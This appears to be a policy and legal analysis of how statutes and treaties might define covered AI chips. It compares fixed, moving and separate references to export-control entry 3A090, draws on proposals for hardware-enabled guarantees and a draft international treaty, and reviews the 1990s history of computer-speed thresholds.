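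Wassenaar's established measure of computer speed, adjusted peak performance, doesn't suit AI chips either. It counts operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which matter in scientific simulation, while AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. By this measure, Nvidia's B300 is about thirty times slower than the older B200, with a little over 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second against roughly 37 trillion, because Nvidia gave up scientific performance to improve the chip for AI.

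Governments have started to work around the consensus rule. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* says that the EU placed its new controls in a separate "500" series. The lawyer Jocelyn Pitet notes that the update incorporates additional commitments as well as the formal groups' decisions. Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* describes the result as closer to the American position. This approach can bring friendly countries' lists together without Russia's agreement, but it leaves China out. It also aligns only export rules, so Germany would still need a new law to require a meter in a Frankfurt data center.

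### Why China would refuse an American list

China has reason to reject 3A090 as the definition of which chips its own safety duties cover, since BIS wrote the entry to limit Chinese military computing. China might agree to report large training runs but still refuse to cite 3A090, because citing it would imply that the export controls were legitimate.

The duty could also help the United States enforce those controls. Under a worldwide mandate, China might have to declare how many covered chips it had and where they were. An honest declaration would include smuggled chips, possibly hundreds of thousands of them. American investigators could compare the figures with Nvidia's sales records and learn which smuggling routes to close. China would therefore have a strong reason to underreport its smuggled chips, which are the ones a verifier most needs to find.

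The American rules also treat companies differently depending on where they are headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that license requirements apply to Chinese-headquartered companies in every destination outside the United States. A Chinese-owned data center in France therefore needs a license for chips that a French-owned competitor can buy without one. This ownership rule is separate from the definition of the chips, but a government may not care about the distinction when the same code is used for both.

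Friendlier governments have a different objection. If a treaty referred to whatever version of 3A090 was in force, BIS could change every signatory's obligations by amending its own regulations. Its 2023 rewrite would have done so with less than a month's notice. Few parliaments would give a foreign agency that power, even if they trusted its technical judgment.

The actions of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in November 2026 would not reassure potential signatories. BIS required licenses for Brazil and four other countries and let the Secretary of Commerce designate more. It also listed possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, such as import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. BIS has rarely changed the chip definition, but a signatory would still have to trust it not to use the definition as leverage in a later dispute.

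The existing thresholds might not even favor the United States. Suppose an American and a Chinese chip both have a TPP of 2,300. The American chip is made in a more advanced factory and needs 400 square millimeters of silicon, so its performance density is 5.75 and it falls under paragraph .b. The Chinese chip needs 800 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9 and the entry doesn't cover it. An export agency can reasonably ignore the less efficient chip, but American negotiators would have no reason to accept a treaty that metered the American chip and exempted a Chinese chip that is just as fast.

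### How much the United States could do anyway

A country can use the formula without accepting the American list, which answers part of the objection. A Chinese laboratory can calculate a chip's TPP as easily as an American one. BIS has said that it won't pursue people who obtain a Chinese 3A090 chip solely to test its capabilities, which would let outside laboratories check Huawei's figures. A treaty could adopt the formula, leave out the export-control code and have its members set the thresholds.

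Foreign consent may also matter less than it seems, because most frontier chips come from companies under US jurisdiction. If Congress required Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon to include a feature in their designs, foreign buyers of those chips would get it too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI data placing about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. A US mandate could therefore cover most of that performance, and a US-China agreement would cover roughly 90%. These shares are based on where clusters are located, not on who designed or controls them.

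This is a good reason to start with an American mandate, but a much weaker reason to expect other countries to trust it. Foreign governments may see an American location check as a way for the United States to watch their data centers. China could respond by steering buyers toward Huawei, which would reduce the share of chips that the United States can influence.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that a country can enforce its own export controls with a mechanism that other countries don't trust, but an international agreement needs one that they do. The paper suggests an openly reviewed design, a jointly developed one, or two security processors from rival blocs whose outputs must match. It estimates that using two processors might raise the cost of the security features from, for example, 5% to 10% of the chip's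 cost. That could be acceptable for a data-center processor, but it would be hard to justify on cheaper chips, so the choice of covered chips affects which security design is practical.

### How proposals for a global regime define a chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security processor that would sit with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and verify or restrict what the chip does. Aarne and Petrie leave open several questions about which chips to cover, including which chips are relevant to AI, which of those need a flexHEG, whether gaming cards should be exempt, and how large a cluster of chips without flexHEGs a country may allow.

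The answers depend partly on how widely governments deploy flexHEGs. In a targeted deployment, governments would require them only for chips whose user or purpose raises particular concern. The parties could name the facilities or shipments involved and might not need a general chip definition. In a comprehensive deployment, every new data-center AI chip above some performance threshold would need a flexHEG, so all participating countries would have to agree on the threshold.

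The paper treats 3A090 as a starting point and explicitly doesn't propose its exact thresholds. Aarne and Petrie argue that the 2023 version appears to have covered the relevant chips, because smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. The H20, which Nvidia sold legally, is an important exception, so the claim is stronger for training than for AI computing in general.

The paper would set a lower threshold for registering chips than for modifying them, since adding a chip to a registry costs little. It would probably exempt gaming cards, on the grounds that inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice a company or government gathering large numbers of them. Both ideas are sensible, though the exemption depends on inspectors having access to the data centers where the cards might be held.

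*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a global system for blocking dangerously large training runs. It would include an export-control regime in which a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations set thresholds for processing speed, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed. The proposal includes no numbers for these thresholds. Its global chip registry would define chips differently, using standardized benchmarks such as MLPerf, which measure how quickly hardware completes real AI tasks.

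A benchmark reflects what a chip can do better than TPP does, but it is a poor legal test. The result depends on software as well as hardware, so a chip could become covered after a software update. A manufacturer could also put little effort into tuning a chip that it wanted to keep below the threshold. And if the registry and the export regime used different measures, a chip could need an export license without appearing in the registry that officials would use to check for diversion.

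The choice of institution matters as much as the measure. China isn't a member of the G7 or the OECD, and the working group proposed for the registry draws on American and European agencies and on Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China would have little more reason to accept that group's thresholds than BIS's. A United Nations council would avoid this problem but would probably take longer to agree.

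The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has the most exact numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define AI chips loosely, as specialized circuits designed mainly for AI plus other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for it. They leave a more precise definition to an annex. The precise limit applies to clusters. One "H100-equivalent" is a TPP of 15,824, calculated with the same formula as in 3A090, and any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a monitored facility:

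Computing limit = 16 × 15,824 = 253,184 TPP

Memory limit = 16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

A cluster is covered if it exceeds either limit. Its chips must be in the same place, have fast enough links between machines, or be networked to work together. One limit is 16 because, even under favorable assumptions, a cluster of that size would need about two years to complete 10^24 operations, the largest training run the treaty would allow.

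| Chip | Number that exceeds the computing limit | Number that exceeds the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (96 GB) | 107 | 14 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 38 | 41 |

This definition covers H20s in groups of 14 or more, because any such group exceeds the memory limit. It also solves the problem of gaming cards without requiring meters in home computers, because few people own the 38 cards needed to meet the definition.

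The draft is flawed because it sets no minimum speed for the individual chips it adds up. Many new laptops contain a small AI processor that performs about 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 400. An office with 633 of these laptops would exceed the computing limit. Because the definition of AI chips includes such processors and the laptops are in one place, the treaty, read literally, would require the company to move them to a monitored facility. The annex could fix this by excluding chips below a low TPP threshold.

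Enforcement problems would be harder to fix. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may find it quite difficult to locate groups of fewer than 100. The treaty would therefore rely on sales records, domestic police and whistleblowers to find the smallest clusters it covers.

### Who would update the definition

| Definition | Who would update it | How |
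|---|---|---|
| 3A090 | BIS | By rule, with no duty to publish a proposal first |
| EU control list | European Commission | By delegated act, usually once a year |
| FlexHEG proposal | Member states, through an international body | By continuing negotiation toward consensus |
| Compute Pause Button | A multilateral council | By regular updates that countries enforce through national agencies |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | The director-general of a technical body | By proposals that the United States or China can veto |

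The draft treaty does the most to answer China's objection, because it gives China the same veto as the United States. Other countries would gain less, because the executive council starts with only those two members. Brazil or Germany, for example, would replace a definition that the United States controls with one that the United States and China control together. The council could admit more members, but each would also have a veto.

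The director-general could make some urgent changes immediately, including to the size of a covered cluster, but they would expire after 30 days unless the council approved them. The director-general could not change the definition of an AI chip this way. If a company invented a processor whose performance TPP measured badly, either government could block a correction indefinitely.

The proposals also differ on which way thresholds should move. Aarne and Petrie would let the permitted size of unequipped clusters rise or fall with the evidence. They expect it will be enough to govern the most powerful models at any given time, because the companies with the most computing power can use it to build defenses against weaker models. Scher and colleagues want to stop the frontier from advancing at all, and suggest that the limit of 16 might have to fall to 8.

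A veto suits the first approach better than the second. When the two governments disagree, the old number stays in force, but better algorithms let people do more with the same chips. If algorithms improve threefold each year, which is the low estimate, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do after two years of deadlock what takes 144 today. The draft treaty would restrict research on such algorithms to slow this down, so its chip definition would stay useful only if those restrictions, which are much harder to carry out, also worked.

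## Choosing a fixed, a moving or a separate definition

Hardware changes, so a domestic statute, like a treaty, must let someone update its chip definition. If the statute borrows the definition in 3A090, the drafter must also decide whether BIS's later amendments will apply. The main options are short enough to fit in a definitions section.

| Option | Model clause |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference | A covered chip is an integrated circuit that meets the criteria in paragraph .a or .b of ECCN 3A090 as in effect on January 1, 2027. |
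| Moving reference | A covered chip is an integrated circuit that meets the criteria in paragraph .a or .b of ECCN 3A090, as BIS may amend or renumber it. |
| Moving reference with safeguards | A covered chip is one that meets those criteria as amended, or that met them on January 1, 2027. An amendment that adds chips creates no hardware duty for 24 months, and the regulator may reject it within 180 days. |
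| Separate definition | A covered chip is a processor designed or marketed for data centers with a total processing performance of 2,200 or more, calculated as ECCN 3A090 provided on January 1, 2027. The regulator may change the number or the exclusions after public comment, with 24 months' notice of any new hardware duty. |

The three clauses that use the entry's criteria would also need a line saying that Note 1's foundry presumption does not apply. The 2,200 threshold in the last clause is only an example, low enough to include the H20 at 2,368.

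### How courts read a reference with no date

A statute that cites only "ECCN 3A090" leaves open which version applies. American courts use a rule of thumb called the reference canon to decide such questions. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a reference to a general subject adopts the law on that subject as it stands when a question comes up, but a reference to a particular title or section adopts the text as it stood when Congress passed the referring statute. The 1945 law in *Jam* gave international organizations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. The Court read this as a general reference, so the organizations lost some protection when Congress later narrowed foreign governments' immunity.

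By that test, a citation to 3A090 looks specific, so a manufacturer could argue that chips BIS added later aren't covered. The Supreme Court's six-to-three decision in *Brown v. United States* (2024) helps this argument. The case concerned a federal sentencing law that counted earlier state drug crimes if they involved a controlled substance as defined in a cited section of another act. That definition depends on drug schedules that the attorney general updates every year. One defendant argued that the reference was general, so it incorporated later changes to the schedules, but the majority found it hard to see a citation to a numbered section as anything but specific.

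The Court, though, used the drug schedules in force when the defendant committed the state crime, not those in force at the date of the sentencing law, mainly because that law deals with a defendant's past record. A court reading a chip mandate could similarly choose a date that suits the law's purpose, such as the day the chip was sold.

The dissenters thought a reference to drug schedules that change every year should change with them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned that constant doubt about which version applies would make statutes with cross-references "entirely unworkable", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Conviction timing is key to solving defunct drug charge sentencing row*. 3A090 resembles the drug schedules because an agency keeps it up to date. The rule in *Jam* concerns statutes that cite other statutes, so a court might treat a citation to a regulation differently.

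*Repairing the Reference Canon* (Hartnett, 2025) argues that references to federal statutes and court rules should always include later amendments, however specific the references are. Hartnett points to an early federal law that required federal courts to follow the procedure of the state where they sat. Courts read it to mean state procedure as it stood in 1789. By 1848, New York's courts were using a new code, while federal courts in New York were supposed to follow rules almost 60 years old. Congress ended the mismatch in 1872 by requiring federal courts to follow current state procedure.

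Other wording in the same statute can also settle whether a reference is fixed or moving. The U.S. Senate's AI OVERWATCH text ties its country groups and its meaning of total processing performance to January 1, 2026, but puts no date on its reference to 3A090. A court could infer that the drafters knew how to fix a reference to a date and chose not to do so for 3A090. Writing "as in effect on" a date, or "as amended", would be safer and would avoid a lawsuit over which was meant.

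### Delegation, vetoes and fair notice

A moving reference lets BIS change a domestic duty, which raises the question of how much lawmaking power Congress can give an agency. Since 1928, the Supreme Court has asked whether the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In 2025, with three justices dissenting, the Court applied that test and upheld the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. Keane (2026), in *Nondelegation After Loper Bright*, argues for a stricter test.

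Courts would probably uphold a moving reference to 3A090 under the present test. Its weakness is that the principles guiding BIS come from ECRA and concern exports, so they give BIS little guidance on whether a chip that stays in the United States needs a meter. A mandate could reduce the risk of a court striking the reference down by stating its own purpose and letting its own regulator reject amendments to 3A090 that don't serve that purpose.

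The problem is harder when the outside lawmaker is foreign. *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Larkin, 2015) examines the Lacey Act, under which it can be a federal crime to trade in wildlife or plants obtained in violation of another country's law. Foreign legislators don't answer to Congress and aren't appointed under the US Constitution, whereas BIS is a federal agency whose head is appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. A US statute that automatically followed an international council's thresholds would therefore face a stronger objection than one that followed BIS's.

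Federal agencies have less freedom than Congress when they borrow text from private bodies. *Incorporation by Reference* (Bremer, 2013) discusses the legal bar on "dynamic" incorporation, which stops an agency from automatically adopting future editions of an outside standard. An agency that defined memory bandwidth by an industry standard would have to name the edition and amend its rule to adopt a newer one.

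A veto over BIS's amendments should belong to the regulator rather than to congressional committees. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of one chamber, but has to pass a measure and send it to the president. Congress can still require an agency to report a change and wait before it takes effect. If BIS also runs the mandate, the veto would be a weak check because BIS would be reviewing its own amendments.

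A manufacturer might also object that it had no fair notice of a new duty. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the FCC had adopted its stricter policy after the broadcasts. Publication in the Federal Register normally counts as legal notice, so a company would have trouble using that case against an amendment that applied only to future sales. Its objection would be stronger if a regulator penalized it for chips it had already sold. Even legally sufficient notice, however, can leave a manufacturer too little time to change its hardware.

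### What happened when Congress fixed a computer speed

Congress once wrote a computing threshold into law, which provides the best available test of fixed numbers. In the 1990s the export rules measured a computer's "composite theoretical performance" in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The licensing threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report by Congress's research service. In January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, military buyers needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers above 7,000.

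American computers then turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute. Congress wrote the 2,000 figure into law in the defense act of November 18, 1997, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a faster computer to a third-tier country. If any of five officials objected in writing within 10 days, the exporter needed a license.

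The president could raise the number only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, all the potential military uses of the computers, and how those uses would affect national security. The act used a fixed reference for its list of countries, citing the export regulations "as in effect on June 10, 1997", so anyone checking which countries Congress meant has to find an old copy of the regulations.

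Ordinary computers passed 2,000 MTOPS in less than two years. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), collected manufacturers' figures for October 1999. Its report *Export Controls* (1999) lists Motorola's G4 processor, used in Apple desktop computers, at 2,469 MTOPS and AMD's Athlon at 2,130.

The president had already announced higher levels in July 1999. The civilian licensing level was set by regulation, so it rose from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS immediately, but the notification level was set by statute and stayed at 2,000 until January 2000. Until then, a company selling one fast desktop to a hospital in India had to notify the government and allow it 10 days to object.

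| President's decision | New level under the 1997 act (MTOPS) | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | August 14, 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | February 28, 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 20, 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 5, 2002 |

In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days, but only for later reports. The August increase therefore took the full 180 days, while the one announced in January 2001 took 60, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002). As a result, the 28,000 level lasted 20 days. From March 20, 2001, exporters no longer had to send the notifications, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. The notification level had reached the licensing level, so any computer above it needed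 a license anyway.

The act also required the Commerce Department to check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a third-tier country, and at first the president had no authority to raise that threshold. Congress linked it to the notification level in October 1999. But in January 2002 an official told Congress that the department still had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer fast enough to be worth controlling.

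GAO repeatedly found that the slow procedure had not produced the better decisions it was supposed to. The July 1999 report discussed the health of the computer industry instead of the effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective, because people could link uncontrolled computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS while the licensing threshold for a single machine was 28,000. GAO recommended that a panel of experts look for alternatives. The Commerce and Defense Departments said they were already reviewing the issue, but gave GAO no documents to show it.

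The increase in the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times its 1993 level, is the best evidence on industry influence. A letter from a coalition of computer companies had prompted the review. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002 and named 10 companies that would make them. GAO contacted all 10 and found that only Unisys was producing such a server (*Export Controls*, 2002). Commerce officials said they hadn't formally studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally.

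In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer provisions. A year later most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the 2,000 MTOPS Congress had chosen. This did little harm, because the threshold in use was already 190,000 MTOPS.

The unit of measurement went out of date next. In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS for computers with adjusted peak performance, Wassenaar's 64-bit measure, and 190,000 MTOPS became 0.75 "weighted teraflops". McLoughlin and Fergusson had thought the switch might need Congress's approval, since the 1997 act named MTOPS. The administration sent Congress a report and went ahead. As late as June 2017, a president delegated the duty to write these reports. The 2,000 MTOPS figure is still printed in the US Code, in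 a note under a section that Congress repealed in 2018.

Some of this history looks worse than it was. Through August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers for third-tier countries, and only 141 of them needed a license, so the low threshold meant only paperwork and a short wait for most exporters. But a hardware mandate with the same threshold would have required a new component in every fast desktop. GAO also never concluded that the thresholds should have risen faster. It mainly objected that presidents raised them without the analysis the law required.

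The change of unit shows the risk of freezing a formula. BIS dropped the old measure partly because it counted operations on short numbers, which overstated some computers' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. AI processors depend on those operations, so if Congress had written the improved 2006 formula into a statute, the law would now barely distinguish good AI chips from poor ones.

### Comparing the options

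| Question | Fixed reference | Moving reference | Moving with safeguards | Separate definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it fit the purpose? | Smuggling at first; metering poorly | Smuggling well; metering poorly | Smuggling well; metering somewhat better | Can fit any purpose |
| Can firms apply it? | Yes, from an old text | Yes | Yes, but they must track dates and rejections | Yes, with one more threshold to check |
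| Does it keep up with hardware? | No | Yes, when BIS has an export reason to act | Yes, but late | Only if its regulator acts |
| Does it resist capture by trade policy? | Yes | Weakly | Mostly | Yes, though companies can lobby its regulator |
| Is there notice before a duty changes? | Yes, since only Congress can change it | About a month in past cases | Two years for hardware | Two years for hardware |

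The main problem with a fixed reference is that it covers too many chips, as has already happened with gaming cards. It seldom misses a chip that matters for large training runs, unless it relies on a test that designers can avoid without giving up much speed, such as the 2022 interconnect test.

The moving reference gets a weak mark on capture because nothing in the clause would stop the next trade bargain from changing the definition, although bargains have so far affected only licenses. The safeguards mostly fix this by keeping chips covered even when BIS releases them, but they don't require BIS to add a chip that matters only inside the United States.

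How well a separate definition works depends more on the regulator than on the clause. An agency that never revisits the number turns it into a fixed reference, and an agency that relies on industry forecasts could repeat the mistake of 2002. Ordinary rulemaking offers a protection that the 1997 act lacked, because a court can overturn an agency rule that ignores an important question, while GAO could only criticize a president's incomplete report. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's repeal of a car-safety requirement because the agency hadn't properly considered keeping an airbag rule. A chip mandate would lose that protection if it borrowed ECRA's exemption from court review.

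### One past change and one plausible next one

We can compare the clauses by supposing that Congress had passed each one in October 2022, with the dates adjusted to match, and asking which chips each would have covered after BIS rewrote 3A090 a year later. That rewrite replaced the interconnect test and extended 3A090 to the H800, the small L4 card and the RTX 4090 gaming card.

The fixed reference would have kept the interconnect test, so the H800 would have stayed outside the mandate until Congress acted. The moving reference would have added all three products with 31 days' notice. With the safeguards, the regulator could have rejected the gaming card, and the hardware duty for the H800 would have begun in November 2025. That is late for a chip Nvidia launched in early 2023. A shorter delay for the firmware duty, and no delay for sales reporting, would have covered more H800s.

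The separate definition would have covered the H800 from the start because it ignores the speed of links between chips. It would have left out the RTX 4090 as a gaming product and the L4 as too slow. This comparison is biased toward the separate definition, since its threshold was chosen with later chips in mind. A drafter working in 2022 might well have copied the interconnect test, which looked sensible at the time.

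If BIS doubled the TPP threshold in test .a.1 from 4,800 to 9,600 in 2028 and changed nothing else, the effect would be very small. Nvidia's A100 would stay in the entry because it would still meet test .a.2, the density test. Its TPP of 4,992 on a die of about 826 square millimeters gives a performance density of 6.04. The RTX 4090 would stay for the same reason.

If BIS changed 4,800 to 9,600 everywhere in the entry, the exclusion for products outside the data-center market would also grow, and the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 would leave 3A090. Almost no data-center chips would leave with them, because a chip with a TPP of 4,800 would need a performance density below 1.6. That would require more than 3,000 square millimeters of applicable silicon, the area of nearly four H200 dies.

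| Option | If BIS changes every 4,800 to 9,600 |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Gaming cards stay covered |
| Moving reference | Gaming cards leave at once |
| Moving with safeguards | Gaming cards stay covered |
| Separate definition | No change; gaming cards were never covered |

Here the plain moving reference works better than the one with safeguards, because the floor preserves a mistake. The floor should therefore include a way to release chips from it, such as letting the regulator release a class of chips after publishing its reasons and taking comments.

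The floor would be more useful if BIS also deleted the density tests and controlled only chips with a TPP of 9,600 or more. Under the moving reference, the mandate would stop covering the A100 and the L40S data-center card on the day BIS's rule took effect, but it would still cover the H200. The fixed reference, the floor and the separate definition would all keep the A100 and L40S covered.

### The case against a separate definition

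Companies would object first to having to check every chip against two definitions and follow the amendments to both, when a mistake under either could bring a penalty. This burden is serious if the two laws measure different things, but much smaller if they share a formula, because a company can calculate a chip's TPP once and compare it with both thresholds. A designer that never exports would have less to do under a separate definition, since the model clause has no density test and doesn't require the designer to learn the export rules.

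The mandate would also need someone to run it. BIS already has the chip engineers, and a new office would have to compete with chip companies to hire similar ones. But a separate definition doesn't require a separate technical staff. BIS could check the measurements for both laws while another part of the Commerce Department set the mandate's threshold. That division would make it harder to change the domestic threshold as part of an export negotiation, though both offices would still answer to the same secretary.

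The third objection is that the two definitions would drift apart, and the computer rules show how easily this happens. Until 1998 the government controlled computers above 260 MTOPS for national-security reasons, and another section exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a requirement to notify Congress. The control threshold then rose to 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption no longer covered any controlled computers. BIS didn't remove it until 2006, when it admitted that the number had been "repeatedly overlooked". Both thresholds were in the same agency's regulations, so putting BIS in charge of both definitions would not solve the problem.

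A separate definition is meant to allow some drift from 3A090, but drift is harmful when nobody notices or explains it. The statute could require the regulator to respond in writing within 90 days whenever BIS changes 3A090, either by proposing a matching change or by explaining why the mandate doesn't need one.

The regulator could also publish a table mapping one definition to the other. BIS did something similar in 2006, when it listed each old MTOPS threshold beside its replacement. For thresholds without an internationally agreed replacement, it took a chip at the old level, calculated its score under the new formula and rounded up. A threshold of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, became 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

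Someone who used that table as a general conversion chart would also get wrong answers. It converts 12,000 MTOPS to 0.003 in a rule about Libya but 28,000 MTOPS to 0.002 in a rule about foreign-made computers, so the higher old threshold became the lower new one. It also converts 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 for computers but to 0.1 for the technology to develop them.

A table of actual products would be more useful. With the illustrative threshold of 2,200, it might begin like this:

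| Product | TPP | Export entry | Separate definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 3A090.a | Covered |
| Nvidia A30 | 2,640 | 3A090.b | Covered |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Outside 3A090 | Covered |
| Nvidia L4 | About 1,940 | 3A090.a | Not covered |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,704 | 3A090.a | Not covered |
| Standalone high-bandwidth memory | None | 3A090.c | Not covered |

A small company could look up the closest competing chip in the table to see roughly where its own product stands. Each entry should bind the regulator until the regulator corrects it, so that companies can rely on the table without risking a penalty. The designer of an unreleased chip would still have to do the calculation.

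These replies work best for a metering mandate, where the two definitions should differ. They are much weaker for an anti-smuggling mandate, which has to follow BIS's list anyway. A moving reference suits an anti-smuggling mandate better, with a delay for new hardware and a separate provision for chips such as the H20 that BIS restricts by letter.
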